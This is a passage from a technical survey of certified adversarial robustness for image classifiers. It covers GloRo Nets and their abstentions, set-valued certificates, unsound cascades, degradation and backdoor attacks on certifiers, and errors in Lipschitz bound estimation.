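| Kind of abstention | What triggers it | What an answer guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| ⊥ in a GloRo Net | The certified radius is too small | The underlying model gives the same class everywhere within ε |
| Learned detection class | A trained output scores highest | Nothing about the single input, unless a verifier checks it |
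| Low confidence | A confidence score is below a threshold | At most a limit on the error rate over many inputs |
| Randomized smoothing | The vote among noisy copies is too close | The smoothed classifier's true answer, except with probability α |

**A learned detection class.** Sheikholeslami, Lotfi and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Robust Classification of Adversarial Examples with Detection*, added an output with its own weights and trained it to win on attacked images. They wanted provable guarantees because attackers had broken most earlier detection methods. Let z_y be the score of the true class, z_a the score of the detection class and z_k the score of any other class. The method verifies a clean image if

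max(z_y, z_a) ≥ z_k

for every other class k and every permitted change to the image. Any altered copy then gets either the right class or an abstention.

One part of the training loss measures the network's error on the worst permitted change to each image, against either the true class or the detection class, whichever is closer. So unlike ⊥ in a GloRo Net, the detection class is sometimes a correct answer, though it still counts as an error on a clean image.

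The verification starts from the clean image and its true label, which a deployed system does not have, so a class output alone carries no certificate. If a GloRo Net certifies an image at radius ε, every image within 2ε of it gets the same class or ⊥, which is a similar guarantee over a wider ball. Tramèr found the same factor of two between detecting attacks and classifying correctly despite them, so a detection result at one radius is best compared with a GloRo Net tested at half that radius.

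In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Joint Classification and Multiple Explicit Detection Classes* (2022), Baharlouei, Sheikholeslami and colleagues argue that a single detection class cannot always catch every altered image. Adding more classes did not work well on its own, because several of them learned to catch the same images. On CIFAR-10, a network with ten detection classes did worse than a network with one. Penalizing unused detection classes fixed this.

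On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.4 per pixel, an attack fooled the network with several detection classes on 3.91% of images, the network with one detection class on 4.15%, and a network trained with a similar certified method but no detection class on 6.68%. The networks with detection classes made more errors on clean images, 4.97% with several classes and 4.74% with one, compared with 2.27% without any.

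In selective classification, a system abstains when its confidence score, usually the largest softmax probability, is too low. Researchers evaluate such a system by its coverage, the share of inputs it answers, and its accuracy on those inputs (*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, 2025). In these terms, the GloRo Net on CIFAR-100 had a coverage of 36% and an accuracy of 78%.

According to *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), Geifman and El-Yaniv showed in 2017 how to reject enough inputs to keep the error rate below a chosen level with high probability. This guarantee applies to the error rate over many inputs drawn from the same source, so it does not cover an attacker who picks the inputs.

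High confidence does not imply a large certified radius. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten leaves the radius unchanged, but in the earlier three-class example it raises the top probability from 0.68 to more than 0.999, which would exceed most confidence thresholds.

The GloRo test resembles a confidence gate whose score is the margin divided by its Lipschitz bound. This probably explains why its answers are more accurate than the underlying model's. A designer who cares only about accuracy on ordinary images could tune the threshold for that instead of deriving it from a radius.

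Randomized smoothing abstains when its samples are inconclusive. If the network assigns 52 of 100 noisy copies of an image to one class and 48 to another, the difference could easily be chance, so at α = 0.001 the procedure abstains. If the split is 5,200 to 4,800 among 10,000 copies, it answers. Drawing more samples can thus remove an abstention, whereas a GloRo Net returns the same ⊥ however often one runs it. The smoothed answer may have a tiny certified radius, because the prediction procedure only has to identify the class. A GloRo Net would reject an image with such a small certified radius.

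When *Robust Privacy* (2026) measures certified radii, it reports all abstentions from smoothing, because leaving them out would overstate the guarantee. When it tests defences against attackers who try to extract information from a model, it makes the smoothed classifier always return a label. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the model abstained, which would make the defence look better than it was.

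## Answering with a set of classes instead of abstaining

Some abstentions come from overlapping labels, as with the EuroSAT highway images. If a satellite image shows a highway crossing a river, both classes should score high, but local robustness requires a gap between their scores. Leino and Fredrikson argued that an attacker who can only switch the answer between two reasonable labels does little harm, and they built networks that can return both labels.

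### Why top-k robustness is not a relaxation

Researchers often score classifiers with many classes by top-k accuracy, which counts a prediction as correct if the true class is in Fᵏ(x), the set of the k classes with the highest scores. By analogy, a model is top-k robust at x if Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x) for every x′ within ε of x. Classes may change order inside the set, but none may enter or leave it.

A top-1 robust prediction may not be top-2 robust, even though a top-1 accurate prediction is always top-2 accurate. For example, if the third score of the three-class network from the earlier sections is raised to 0.8, the scores are 2.0, 1.2 and 0.8. At ε = 0.25, the leads compare with the margin bounds as follows.

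| Pair | Lead | Most the lead can shrink |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1 over class 2 | 0.8 | 0.71 |
| Class 1 over class 3 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Class 2 over class 3 | 0.4 | 0.71 |

No other class can overtake class 1, so the prediction is top-1 robust. If the lower layers can amplify an input change as much as their bound allows, class 3 can overtake class 2, and the top two change from {1, 2} to {1, 3}. A network that required top-2 robustness would therefore abstain on this image, which an ordinary GloRo Net certifies.

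Leino and Fredrikson therefore defined relaxed top-K robustness, which requires top-k robustness for at least one k from 1 to K. With K = 1, this is local robustness, and each increase in K adds another way to meet the requirement.

### The abstain score for sets

The construction compares every class inside the top k with every class outside it. For a class j in Fᵏ(x), let

m_jᵏ(x) = f_j(x) − max over i ∉ Fᵏ(x) of [ f_i(x) + εK_ij ].

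This is the lead that class j is certain to keep over every class outside the set. The set is safe if its weakest member keeps a lead, and the network may use whichever k works best:

mᵏ(x) = min over j ∈ Fᵏ(x) of m_jᵏ(x)

m(x) = max over k ≤ K of mᵏ(x)

y_⊥ = max over i of f_i(x) − m(x).

The highest class score beats ⊥ exactly when m(x) is positive. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the ordinary abstain score.

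In the original example, the scores are 2.0, 1.2 and −2.0, and the ordinary GloRo Net abstains at ε = 0.3. For k = 1, class 1 needs a score above 1.2 + 0.85 = 2.05, so m¹ ≈ −0.05. For k = 2, only class 3 is outside the set. Class 1 keeps a lead of 2.8 over it and class 2 keeps a lead of 2.35, so m² is the smaller lead, about 2.35. The abstain score is then 2.0 − 2.35 = −0.35, and the network can answer "class 1 or class 2".

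The proof follows the one for a single class. If the network does not abstain, some k has mᵏ(x) > 0, so each class in Fᵏ(x) leads each class outside it by more than that lead can shrink within distance ε of x. The same k classes therefore have the highest scores throughout that region.

Training uses the same losses as before, with the new abstain score. In the example, the softmax probability of ⊥ at ε = 0.3 falls from 42% to 6%, so the loss puts much less pressure on the network to separate classes 1 and 2. Because the formula takes the largest margin over k, the set size can differ from image to image.

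### One set for the whole ball

The printed definition of relaxed top-K robustness orders its quantifiers differently from the explanation beside it. The definition requires that for every x′ within ε of x, some k ≤ K satisfies Fᵏ(x) = Fᵏ(x′), so k may vary with x′.

Suppose the input is a single number x, and classes A, B and C have scores 1, 0.5 − x and 0. At x = 0 the order is A, B, C. Let ε = 0.6 and K = 2. When x is below −0.5, B overtakes A, but the top two are still {A, B}. When x is above 0.5, C overtakes B, but A is still first. Every permitted change therefore preserves either the top class or the top two, so the printed definition holds. Yet neither {A} as the top class nor {A, B} as the top two holds over the whole ball, so a network has no set to certify as its answer.

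The printed version does guarantee that an attacker cannot force a class from outside the original top K, because if Fᵏ(x′) = Fᵏ(x) for some k ≤ K, the top class at x′ is one of those K. But a user who receives a set needs that particular set to be stable. The construction provides this, because in their proof in *Supplementary Material*, Leino and Fredrikson fix one k before considering any x′. On the number line, m¹ and m² are both −0.1, so the network abstains even though the printed definition holds.

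The midpoint argument also carries over with a fixed k. If the network certifies one set at x₁ and another at x₂, and the inputs are at most 2ε apart, then both sets consist of the highest-scoring classes at the midpoint, so one must contain the other. A region labelled {highway} can border on a region labelled {highway, river}, which can border on one labelled {river}. The regions for {highway} and {river} alone must still be more than 2ε apart, but the network no longer has to output ⊥ between them.

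### Choosing which classes may go together

Relaxed top-K robustness allows any classes to be grouped together. On CIFAR-100, a network that could output up to five classes certified sets such as "bus, streetcar" and "oak tree, pine tree", but also "skyscraper, dolphin" and "keyboard, snake".

Affinity robustness limits which classes the network may group together. A designer lists the permitted groups, called affinity sets, and the network may certify Fᵏ(x) only if one of these sets contains it. The maximum in the formula for m(x) then covers only the values of k that meet this condition. Every class normally belongs to at least one affinity set, so any single class is an acceptable answer.

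For EuroSAT, Leino and Fredrikson allowed any class to appear with "highway" and "river", because roads and rivers cross every kind of land and can look alike in a small patch. A second version also allowed annual and permanent crops to appear together. For CIFAR-100, they used the dataset's 20 superclasses, each containing five related classes.

### What the larger sets gained

The table gives the results at a radius of 0.141. Here, an image counts as correct for VRA if its certified set contains its label. The last column, calculated from the other two, is the share of certified sets that contain the label.

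| Dataset | Guarantee | VRA | Rejection rate | Label in the set when the network answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | Single class | 74.9% | 20.4% | 94% |
| EuroSAT | Highway and river affinity | 79.8% | 17.0% | 96% |
| EuroSAT | The same, with crops | 81.9% | 15.1% | 96% |
| EuroSAT | Relaxed top-3 | 90.8% | 7.3% | 98% |
| CIFAR-100 | Single class | 28.1% | 64.0% | 78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Superclass affinity | 32.3% | 59.9% | 81% |
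| CIFAR-100 | Relaxed top-5 | 36.0% | 56.2% | 82% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Single class | 22.4% | 63.9% | 62% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Relaxed top-5 | 27.7% | 44.7% | 50% |

The single-class VRA on Tiny-ImageNet is the figure in the 2021 GloRo paper; the conference version of *Relaxing Local Robustness* prints 21.0%.

On EuroSAT, the top-3 network certified 72% of the highway images that the ordinary GloRo Net had rejected. It typically answered "highway, residential buildings" when a road ran past houses, and "highway" with a type of crop when a road crossed fields. Allowing only a few plausible confusions gained 7 points, compared with 16 for the top-3 network.

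On Tiny-ImageNet, the top-5 network answered on 19 more of every 100 images, but its VRA rose by only about 5 points. Half of its certified sets omitted the true label, even though each could hold up to five classes.

The scoring is also generous because VRA uses the largest set when the network certifies several for one image. If the network certifies both {highway} and {highway, river, pasture} for an image labelled "pasture", the image counts as correct. This matters most on EuroSAT, where 56% of certified images had more than one certified set, compared with 24% on CIFAR-100. A system that always reported the smallest set would give more precise answers but score lower.

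### Easier criterion or better training

Part of the gain is automatic, because a looser test accepts more images. Leino and Fredrikson suggest that the looser objective also helps a network learn robust boundaries. They cite CIFAR-100, where the top-5 network gave a top-1 guarantee to 5% of the images that the ordinary GloRo Net had rejected, or about 3% of the test set.

The totals weaken this argument. The top-5 network gave a top-1 guarantee on about 80% of the images it certified, or roughly 35% of the test set, while the ordinary GloRo Net certified a single class on 36%. So about as many images must have lost a top-1 guarantee as gained one. On EuroSAT, the same calculation gives top-1 guarantees on about 74% of the test set for the top-3 network and 80% for the ordinary one. The extra certified images on both datasets therefore seem to come from the easier criterion.

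There is better evidence that it helps to train for the exact guarantee one wants. On CIFAR-100, 22% of the images that the top-5 network certified had a set of classes that did not fit inside a superclass. Rejecting all of these images would raise the rejection rate from 56.2% to about 66%. The network trained for superclass affinity rejected only 59.9%, and it certified 34% of the images whose sets did not fit. The 66% estimate may be too high, since some of these images may also have had a smaller certified set that did fit.

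Leino and Fredrikson also conclude that the top-5 network mostly learned the superclasses without supervision, because 78% of its certified images had sets that fitted inside a single superclass. Most certified images had a top-1 guarantee, though, which means a set of one class, and such a set always fits inside a superclass. Most of that 78% is therefore not evidence that the network learned the hierarchy.

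### Collision avoidance for drones

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft to choose one of five advisories: strong left, weak left, clear of conflict, weak right or strong right. The original lookup table takes up about 2 gigabytes, which is too large for many drones, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to approximate it (Leino, Fromherz and colleagues, 2021, *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification*).

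Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) introduced a weaker guarantee in *DeepSafe* called targeted robustness, which means that no input in a region receives one particular wrong label. Their example is a traffic-light classifier that must never confuse green with red but may sometimes call a green light yellow. They grouped ACAS Xu inputs with the same correct advisory into clusters and ran a complete verifier on the 40 densest, with a limit of 12 hours each. The verifier proved 18 clusters safe against every wrong advisory and 9 more against only some, and it timed out on the rest. *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) gives a later count of 177 regions proved safe, 52 of them only against specific labels.

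Leino and Fredrikson expressed a similar property with affinity sets by allowing only neighbouring advisories to appear together, so {weak left, clear of conflict} is acceptable but {weak left, weak right} is not. They trained a GloRo Net with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons at ε = 0.01. It had 85.8% clean accuracy and 74.9% VRA, and rejected 19.5% of inputs. It certifies a batch in milliseconds, while the verifier took an average of 7.6 hours for each region it certified and timed out on 16% of regions.

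These rejection and timeout rates are hard to compare. The verifier checked an existing network and searched for the largest safe radius, while Leino and Fredrikson trained a new network to pass their test at one fixed radius. The ACAS Xu data are not public, so Leino and Fredrikson generated random inputs and labelled them with a public ACAS Xu network. They chose ε as half the smallest distance they found between two inputs with different labels, about 0.02. That distance depends on the number of inputs sampled, because points on either side of the labelling network's decision boundaries can be arbitrarily close. The experiment also lacks a GloRo Net trained for single-class robustness on the same data, so it doesn't show how much the affinity sets helped.

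### What a set leaves out

A set of five classes tells a user less than one class, but VRA counts both equally. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation using Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2024) proposes a measure that gives less credit for vaguer answers. Its method certifies a label for each pixel in a street scene. If the predictions for noisy copies of an image vary between "car" and "truck" at some pixel, ordinary smoothing may abstain there, but this method can certify "vehicle". It uses one batch of noisy copies to choose how general each pixel's label should be and a fresh batch to certify it, since reusing the first would invalidate the statistical test. On four datasets, it abstained less often than the previous method and scored higher on the proposed measure, even though general labels earned less credit.

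Someone also has to decide which confusions are harmless. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) introduced *cost-sensitive robustness*, which represents that decision as a matrix with a cost for each pair of true class and wrong class. The matrix can be more precise than affinity sets because it can treat the two directions of a confusion differently. For the traffic light, it could permit reading green as yellow but forbid the reverse, while an affinity set must permit or forbid both. But the matrix applies only to images whose true class is known. *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses the same kind of matrix with probabilistic certificates.

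Other certificates for top-k predictions also start from a given label. Leino and Fredrikson describe an earlier method by Jia and colleagues that uses randomized smoothing to certify how far an image can change before one class drops out of the top k. Its evaluation used the true class, which a deployed system doesn't know. Leino and Fredrikson estimate that an adapted version would take about a minute per image to certify relaxed top-K robustness. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025), which covers attackers who replace one patch of an image, still certifies that one given label stays in the top k.

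Conformal prediction also answers with sets of classes, calibrated to contain the true label with a chosen probability. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses Lipschitz bounds to keep such a guarantee when an attacker alters the inputs. Unlike a relaxed top-K certificate, this guarantee concerns whether the set contains the true label, but it holds on average over many images, not for each one.

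Later work on GloRo Nets seems to have made little direct use of relaxed top-K and affinity robustness. In 2023, Leino defined robustness for a single class again, and so did Hu and colleagues, even though they were working on ImageNet, whose photographs often show several objects.

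## Forced abstentions and systems that act on them

If a GloRo Net assigns a class to an image, it assigns no other class to any image within 2ε of it, but it may abstain on some of those images. An attacker can therefore sometimes force an abstention with a change of at most 2ε. How much harm this does depends on how the surrounding system handles an abstention (⊥).

### How a small change removes an answer

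In the three-class example, class 1 leads class 2 by 0.8 and the margin bound is 2.83, so the network answers at ε = 0.25. A change of 0.05 to the image could shrink the lead to 0.66, which is below the 0.71 required by the test, and the network would then abstain.

The underlying model F still predicts class 1 for the altered image, because the original had a certificate, but the network abstains. The system receives only the altered image, so it can't tell this case from one in which the original lay near a decision boundary.

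A larger lead prevents this. Suppose that class j leads every rival i at x by more than 2εK_ij. A change of at most ε shrinks each lead by at most εK_ij, so at the altered image x′,

f_j(x′) − f_i(x′) ≥ (y_j − y_i) − εK_ij > 2εK_ij − εK_ij = εK_ij.

The network abstains when an image fails the margin test at radius ε. An image that passes at 2ε will still pass at ε, with the same class, after any change of size up to ε. At ε = 0.14, the example image passes at 0.28, so no change of up to 0.14 can make the network abstain on it.

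The argument relies on using the same K_ij at x and x′, which a global bound allows. A method that recomputes local bounds around x′ may get looser ones and so reject x′ even though x passed at 2ε.

If F assigns different classes to an image x and some point z within 2ε of it, an attacker can force any sound test to abstain by moving x to the midpoint between them. The midpoint is within ε of both x and z, and its class must differ from at least one of theirs, so F is not ε-locally robust there and the test must return ⊥. If the nearest boundary is farther than 2ε but the certified radius is at most 2ε, whether an attacker can force an abstention depends on whether the margin actually shrinks as fast as its bound allows.

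Raising the run-time radius to 2ε would not solve the problem, because the attacker could then target images with certified radii between 2ε and 3ε. The designer should instead keep the run-time test at ε and measure how many test images are classified correctly and pass at 2ε. The system will keep answering those images correctly under any change of size up to ε. The usual verified-robust accuracy (VRA), measured at ε, guarantees this only for a system that ignores ⊥ and always uses F's answer.

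### The price of the 2ε rule

If F is 2ε-locally robust at two points of different classes, the points are more than 4ε apart. At a radius of 36/255, this distance is about 0.56. Most CIFAR-10 images are much farther than that from any image of another class, so they are far enough apart to meet this requirement. Abstentions on these images come from the network's limited margins.

*Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) measured the share of MNIST digits that a certifier could prove robust at several radii, which limit the change to each pixel. The certifier used linear bounds on each neuron instead of Lipschitz bounds.

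| Training | Certified at 0.01 | Certified at 0.02 | Certified at 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.2% | 87.5% | 18.9% |
| Adversarial | 97.8% | 92.1% | 34.4% |
| Certified | 98.3% | 97.3% | 95.7% |

When the radius doubled from 0.02 to 0.04, the ordinarily trained networks lost 69 percentage points and those with certified training lost less than two. The certified-training row probably comes from a separate network for each radius, so the smaller loss applies when a designer trains for the larger radius from the start.

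MNIST is an easy dataset, and the 2ε rule is likely to reduce VRA more on harder ones. On ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt network had a VRA of 41.2% at 36/255, and another, trained for a radius of 1, had 22.4% at that radius. The second network's VRA is at least as high at the smaller radius of 72/255, so the 2ε rule would reduce VRA by at most about 19 points. EMMA training already raises its radius to twice the test radius, which should leave some images with the extra margin.

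### Over-cautious checks

In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022), Leino, Zhang and colleagues argue that any run-time defence that checks local robustness, completely or incompletely, is inherently over-cautious. It flags some inputs that are not adversarial, meaning that the network classifies them consistently with every valid input within ε. An attacker who can't change a classification can therefore still use small changes to make the system reject inputs that it could have classified correctly. Their experiments showed that such attacks work against state-of-the-art certified defences.

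An example on the number line shows why even a complete check has this problem. Suppose the threshold is 0.55, the valid inputs are 0.4 in class 0 and 0.7 in class 1, and the system tests at ε = 0.1. Both valid inputs are 0.15 from the threshold, so both pass. If an attacker moves 0.4 to 0.46, the input is only 0.09 from the threshold and the system abstains. But the only valid input within 0.1 of 0.46 is 0.4, so class 0 would have been a safe answer. Establishing this would require a list of the valid inputs, and no such list exists for photographs.

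The 2ε rule can't protect both points here. They would have to be more than 0.4 apart, and they are only 0.3 apart.

In *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary can exploit failed checks to make a model less useful. This weakens their case for checking predictions at run time, at least where abstaining is harmful. A system that ignores ⊥ avoids this problem, but its users can't tell which answers are certified.

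### Why a second model breaks the guarantee

A natural response to ⊥ is to pass the image to another certified network, an arrangement called a cascade. The system tries several networks in a fixed order and returns the answer of the first one that certifies its own prediction. If none does, it returns the last network's answer without a certificate. Wong and colleagues used cascades in 2018 to raise certified accuracy.

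Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved with a counterexample in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that the combined certificate is unsound even if every network's own certificate is sound. At an image x, the first network abstains and the second certifies class A. At another image x′ within ε of x, the first network certifies class B. The cascade therefore certifies different classes for two images within ε of each other.

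For example, one model could switch from class 0 to class 1 at 0.5 on the number line and another at 0.8, with both tested at ε = 0.1.

| Input | First model | Second model | Cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | ⊥ | class 0 | class 0 |
| 0.62 | class 1 | class 0 | class 1 |

The inputs are 0.07 apart. Each certificate is correct for the model that issued it, but neither covers a switch from one model to the other. On its own, the first model abstains between 0.4 and 0.6, which keeps its two classes apart. The second model fills that gap with answers that may disagree with the first model's answers on either side.

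An image that the first model certifies is also at risk. An attacker can move the input from 0.62 to 0.55, where the first model abstains and the second returns a different class. The first model alone would have returned ⊥, so the fallback turns a forced abstention into a changed answer.

### Cascades under attack

Mangal, Wang and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness and ran it on the cascades trained by Wong and colleagues, which contained two to seven networks each. For each cascade, the table gives the claimed certified accuracy, the share of test images it still classified correctly under attack, and the certified accuracy of its best single network.

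| Dataset and radius | Best single network | Cascade, claimed | Cascade, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 per pixel | 95.5% | 96.3% | 11.2% |
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 56.2% | 65.4% | 7.7% |
| MNIST, ℓ2 radius 1.58 | 43.5% | 75.6% | 43.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 20.6% | 28.3% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 radius 36/255 | 50.3% | 58.7% | 57.2% |

In the first row, the attack found a harmful change for 89% of the images that the cascade classified correctly and claimed to certify. The paper's abstract gives the claimed accuracy as 97%, but its results give 96.3%.

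Mangal and colleagues write that a cascade's accuracy under attack is almost always lower than the certified accuracy of its best single network. This was true of seven of their eight MNIST cascades. On CIFAR-10, all seven cascades stayed above the single network's certified accuracy, and at the ℓ2 radius of 36/255 the attack succeeded on less than 4% of the certified images.

Those CIFAR-10 cascades may still be more robust than any of their members, but there is no proof of this. Accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on true robustness, and a stronger attack can lower that accuracy. On one of the MNIST cascades, a slower version of the same attack reduced accuracy from 7.7% to 4.9%.

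The way Wong and colleagues trained the cascades may explain the poor MNIST results. They trained each later network only on images that the earlier ones could not certify. Training on a small set of hard digits does little to teach a network to classify the others correctly, yet the network may still certify its answers on them.

### A voting scheme that stays sound

Mangal, Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to combine several certified networks without losing the guarantee. Each network votes for its predicted class, and the class with the most votes wins. Networks can have different weights. The ensemble certifies class j only if, for every other class i,

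certified votes for j > uncertified votes for any class + certified votes for i.

The proof considers the worst case for a change of size ε, in which the networks that certified their predictions cannot change their votes but all the others switch to the same rival class i. If the predicted class j still has more votes than i, whichever class i is, the ensemble's prediction cannot change. This test of local robustness is sound, so by the midpoint argument an ensemble that outputs ⊥ whenever the test fails is also globally robust at 2ε.

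An ensemble of three equally weighted networks certifies a class only when at least two of them certify it. In an idealised example, each network is correct and certified on 50 of 100 images, and these sets overlap so that two networks cover each of the first 75 images. The ensemble is then correct and certified on those 75 images.

The real networks in the cascades of Wong and colleagues did not overlap as well, and equal votes did much worse than the best single network. The MNIST cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 96.3% certified only 0.01% of images correctly under equal voting, because its networks were good at different images. Learned weights usually gave more than 99% of the vote to one network. The ensemble's certified accuracy then matched the best single network's in 14 of 15 cases and was lower in the other.

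Mangal, Wang and colleagues also trained three networks independently on all the data, but the networks were too similar for voting to help. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 36/255, the best single network reached 46.1% certified accuracy, compared with 37.1% for voting with equal weights and 42.1% for voting with learned weights. Voting preserves the guarantee, but so far it has not clearly raised certified accuracy on real data.

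### A second test for the same model

Leino and colleagues suggested a slower certifier as a fallback. Using it preserves the guarantee if it is sound and tests the same F at a radius of at least ε, because every class the system outputs is then a certified prediction of F. If the slower certifier runs out of time, the system must return ⊥, which cannot break the guarantee.

Randomized smoothing does not meet this condition, even when applied to the same network. Its certificates hold for the smoothed classifier, which can disagree with F, so a GloRo Net that falls back on smoothing is a cascade of two models.

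A fixed default class also breaks the guarantee. If a system answers "dog" whenever the network abstains, an attacker who forces an abstention on a certified cat changes the answer to "dog". Near a certified image, only F's own prediction can safely replace ⊥. A system can therefore show F's prediction on a rejected image, marked as uncertified, and no change of size ε will turn a certified answer into a different class. Two uncertified answers can still differ however close the images are, so the system is globally robust only if users treat uncertified answers as ⊥.

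A slower certifier can certify images for which the global Lipschitz bound was too loose. It can't certify an altered image that lies within ε of a decision boundary, because F is not locally robust there. Even with a complete certifier, an attacker can still force abstentions on images within 2ε of a boundary.

The slower certifier also adds to the running cost. Lorenz and colleagues express the average cost per input as

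c_total = c_model + a · c_fallback,

where a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. When the fallback costs far more than the model, the total is nearly proportional to a. An attacker who can make the network abstain on every image multiplies the cost by about 1/a. A network that rejects 20% of ordinary images, as on EuroSAT, would cost up to five times as much to run. One that rejects 64%, as on CIFAR-100, would cost only about 1.6 times as much, because its fallback already handles most of the images.

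### Networks trained to abstain on a signal

An attacker with access to the training process can cause abstentions without keeping the input change within any radius. Lorenz and colleagues studied backdoors, which are hidden responses to a trigger known only to the attacker. Their backdoors made a network's certificates fail, whereas earlier ones made the network give a wrong class. On MNIST, the trigger was a white square of 4 × 4 pixels in a corner of the image. In a corner that is normally black, this is an ℓ2 change of 4, far outside the usual radii, so the 2ε rule offers no protection.

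The table gives the share of MNIST images certified at a radius of 0.03 per pixel.

| Training | Ordinary images | Images with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Certified training, no attack | 96.4% | 96.5% |
| Attacker controls the training | 96.3% | 17.0% |
| Certified training, 1% of added images are the attacker's | 96.3% | 45.9% |
| Ordinary training, 1% of added images are the attacker's | 46.8% | 1.4% |

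A buyer who tested the second network on ordinary images would notice nothing unusual. When the trigger is present, the network rejects 83% of images instead of 3.7%, which sends about 22 times as many to the fallback. Across their experiments, Lorenz and colleagues reduced certified robustness by up to 95 percentage points, and the existing backdoor defences they adapted did little to help.

Certified training sometimes resisted data poisoned to cause abstentions. At a radius of 0.05, the network still certified 93.6% of the images with the trigger. But average accuracy on such images was only 8.8% across the radii, so the attack had instead made the network certify many wrong classes.

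These experiments used certifiers based on linear bounds. GloRo Nets also need a clear margin to certify an answer, so training data that prevents a stable margin on triggered images would probably make them abstain too.

### Handing rejected images to a person

A person can judge a rejected image without relying on F, but sending rejected images to a person has the same formal flaw as sending them to a second model. If the network certifies "dog" for a photograph of a cat, and a slightly altered copy is rejected and goes to a person who answers "cat", the combined system has given two classes within ε of each other. This does no harm if the person is right, because the change can only replace a certified mistake with the correct class. The arrangement is therefore as reliable as the reviewer, but the guarantee no longer covers the combined answers.

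Reviewers are also slow. Lorenz and colleagues estimate that a person needs at least seconds where a model needs milliseconds, about a thousand times as long, and an hour of a person's work also costs more than an hour of computing. Suppose a service receives 100,000 images a day and rejects 20% of them, and each review takes five seconds. The reviews then take about 28 hours of work a day. If an attacker submits 50,000 more images a day and the network rejects them all, the reviews take about 97 hours.

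An attacker does not need a sophisticated method to force abstentions. The network rejects many unaltered images and returns ⊥ every time it receives the same one, so an attacker who finds one rejected image can send it repeatedly. A service can filter out exact copies and limit how many reviews each sender may request, but this works only if the images come from a few identifiable senders.

Lorenz and colleagues give an example of an attacker using forced abstentions to block a service. An app store uses a certified model to scan submissions for malware and sends apps it can't certify to human reviewers. The attacker hides a trigger in a software library that many developers use, so honest developers submit apps that the model can't certify. The queue grows until reviewers can't keep up, and the store stops releasing updates and new apps, even though no malware has gotten past the scanner.

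In their other example, a self-driving car asks the driver to take over when it can't certify its reading of a traffic sign. An inconspicuous sticker on a sign can then disable self-driving for every such car that passes.

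## Whether the guarantee holds in the running program

The proofs in the earlier sections assume that every K_ij is a true upper bound and that the network computes its scores with real numbers. In a running GloRo Net, the bounds are estimates and the hardware rounds almost every result to a fixed number of digits, and either can make a certificate false.

### Why power iteration gives too small a norm

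GloRo training estimates the spectral norm of a weight matrix W by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by W and Wᵀ and rescales it to length 1, then measures how much W stretches it. The estimate approaches the true norm from below, but a certificate needs an upper bound on that norm.

Suppose that the three-class network from the earlier sections has one layer below the last, with

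W = [2 0; 0 1],

which doubles the first number and leaves the second alone. The input x = (1.0, 1.2) then gives h = (2.0, 1.2) as before. The norm of W is 2, so the certified radius is 0.8/(√2 · 2) ≈ 0.28. The table shows what happens if power iteration starts from (0.1, 1), which points almost entirely in the direction that W does not stretch.

| Repetitions | Direction of v | Estimated norm | Certified radius |
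|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.1, 1) | 1.01 | 0.56 |
| 1 | (0.4, 1) | 1.19 | 0.48 |
| 2 | (1.6, 1) | 1.78 | 0.32 |
| 3 | (6.4, 1) | 1.98 | 0.29 |
| 4 | (25.6, 1) | 2.00 | 0.28 |

Classes 1 and 2 tie at (0.68, 1.36), which is only 0.36 from x, so a program that stopped after one repetition would wrongly certify class 1 at ε = 0.4. After two repetitions, the radius is still larger than the proof allows, and it is correct only because the margin bound is loose at this input. If the program started from exactly (0, 1), the estimate would stay at 1 no matter how long it ran.

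The number of repetitions needed depends on how close the largest singular value is to the others. *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?* (2025) studies matrices with one singular value of 1 and all the rest slightly smaller. Suppose a layer has 65,536 inputs, the smaller values are all 0.99, and v starts with an equal part in every direction. The 65,535 weaker directions together outweigh the strongest one for more than 200 repetitions, and the estimate stays near 0.99, so a program that stops when the estimate stops changing would stop there. If each of 27 layers has this 1% error, the product of their estimates is 24% too small and the certified radius is 31% too large.

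By the post's calculation, a network of 27 such layers can take at least 1,000 steps per layer to bring the whole bound within 10% of its true value, and 10,000 to bring it within 1%. Each step is a multiplication by a single matrix, so about half as many repetitions are enough if each one uses both W and Wᵀ. According to the post, trained networks should come close to this worst case, because training works against the estimate. That is plausible, since the training loss pushes down only the largest singular value until it reaches the next one, but the post's experiments used constructed matrices, not trained ones.

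The post also proves a bound on the error for a random starting vector. For 65,536 inputs, the error after 1,000 steps is at most 1.3%, except with a probability of about 0.08%. A program could increase its estimate by that amount, but the certificate would then be probabilistic, as in randomized smoothing.

During training, a low estimate does little harm, because the optimiser only uses it to work out which way to move the weights. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024) considers one repetition per training step enough if the program reuses v from the previous step. Only the bounds that a program computes after training have to be true upper bounds.

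### Three errors in the original code

Leino and colleagues released their code with the 2021 paper. Tobler and colleagues found three ways to make the code issue false certificates, in addition to the general problem with power iteration.

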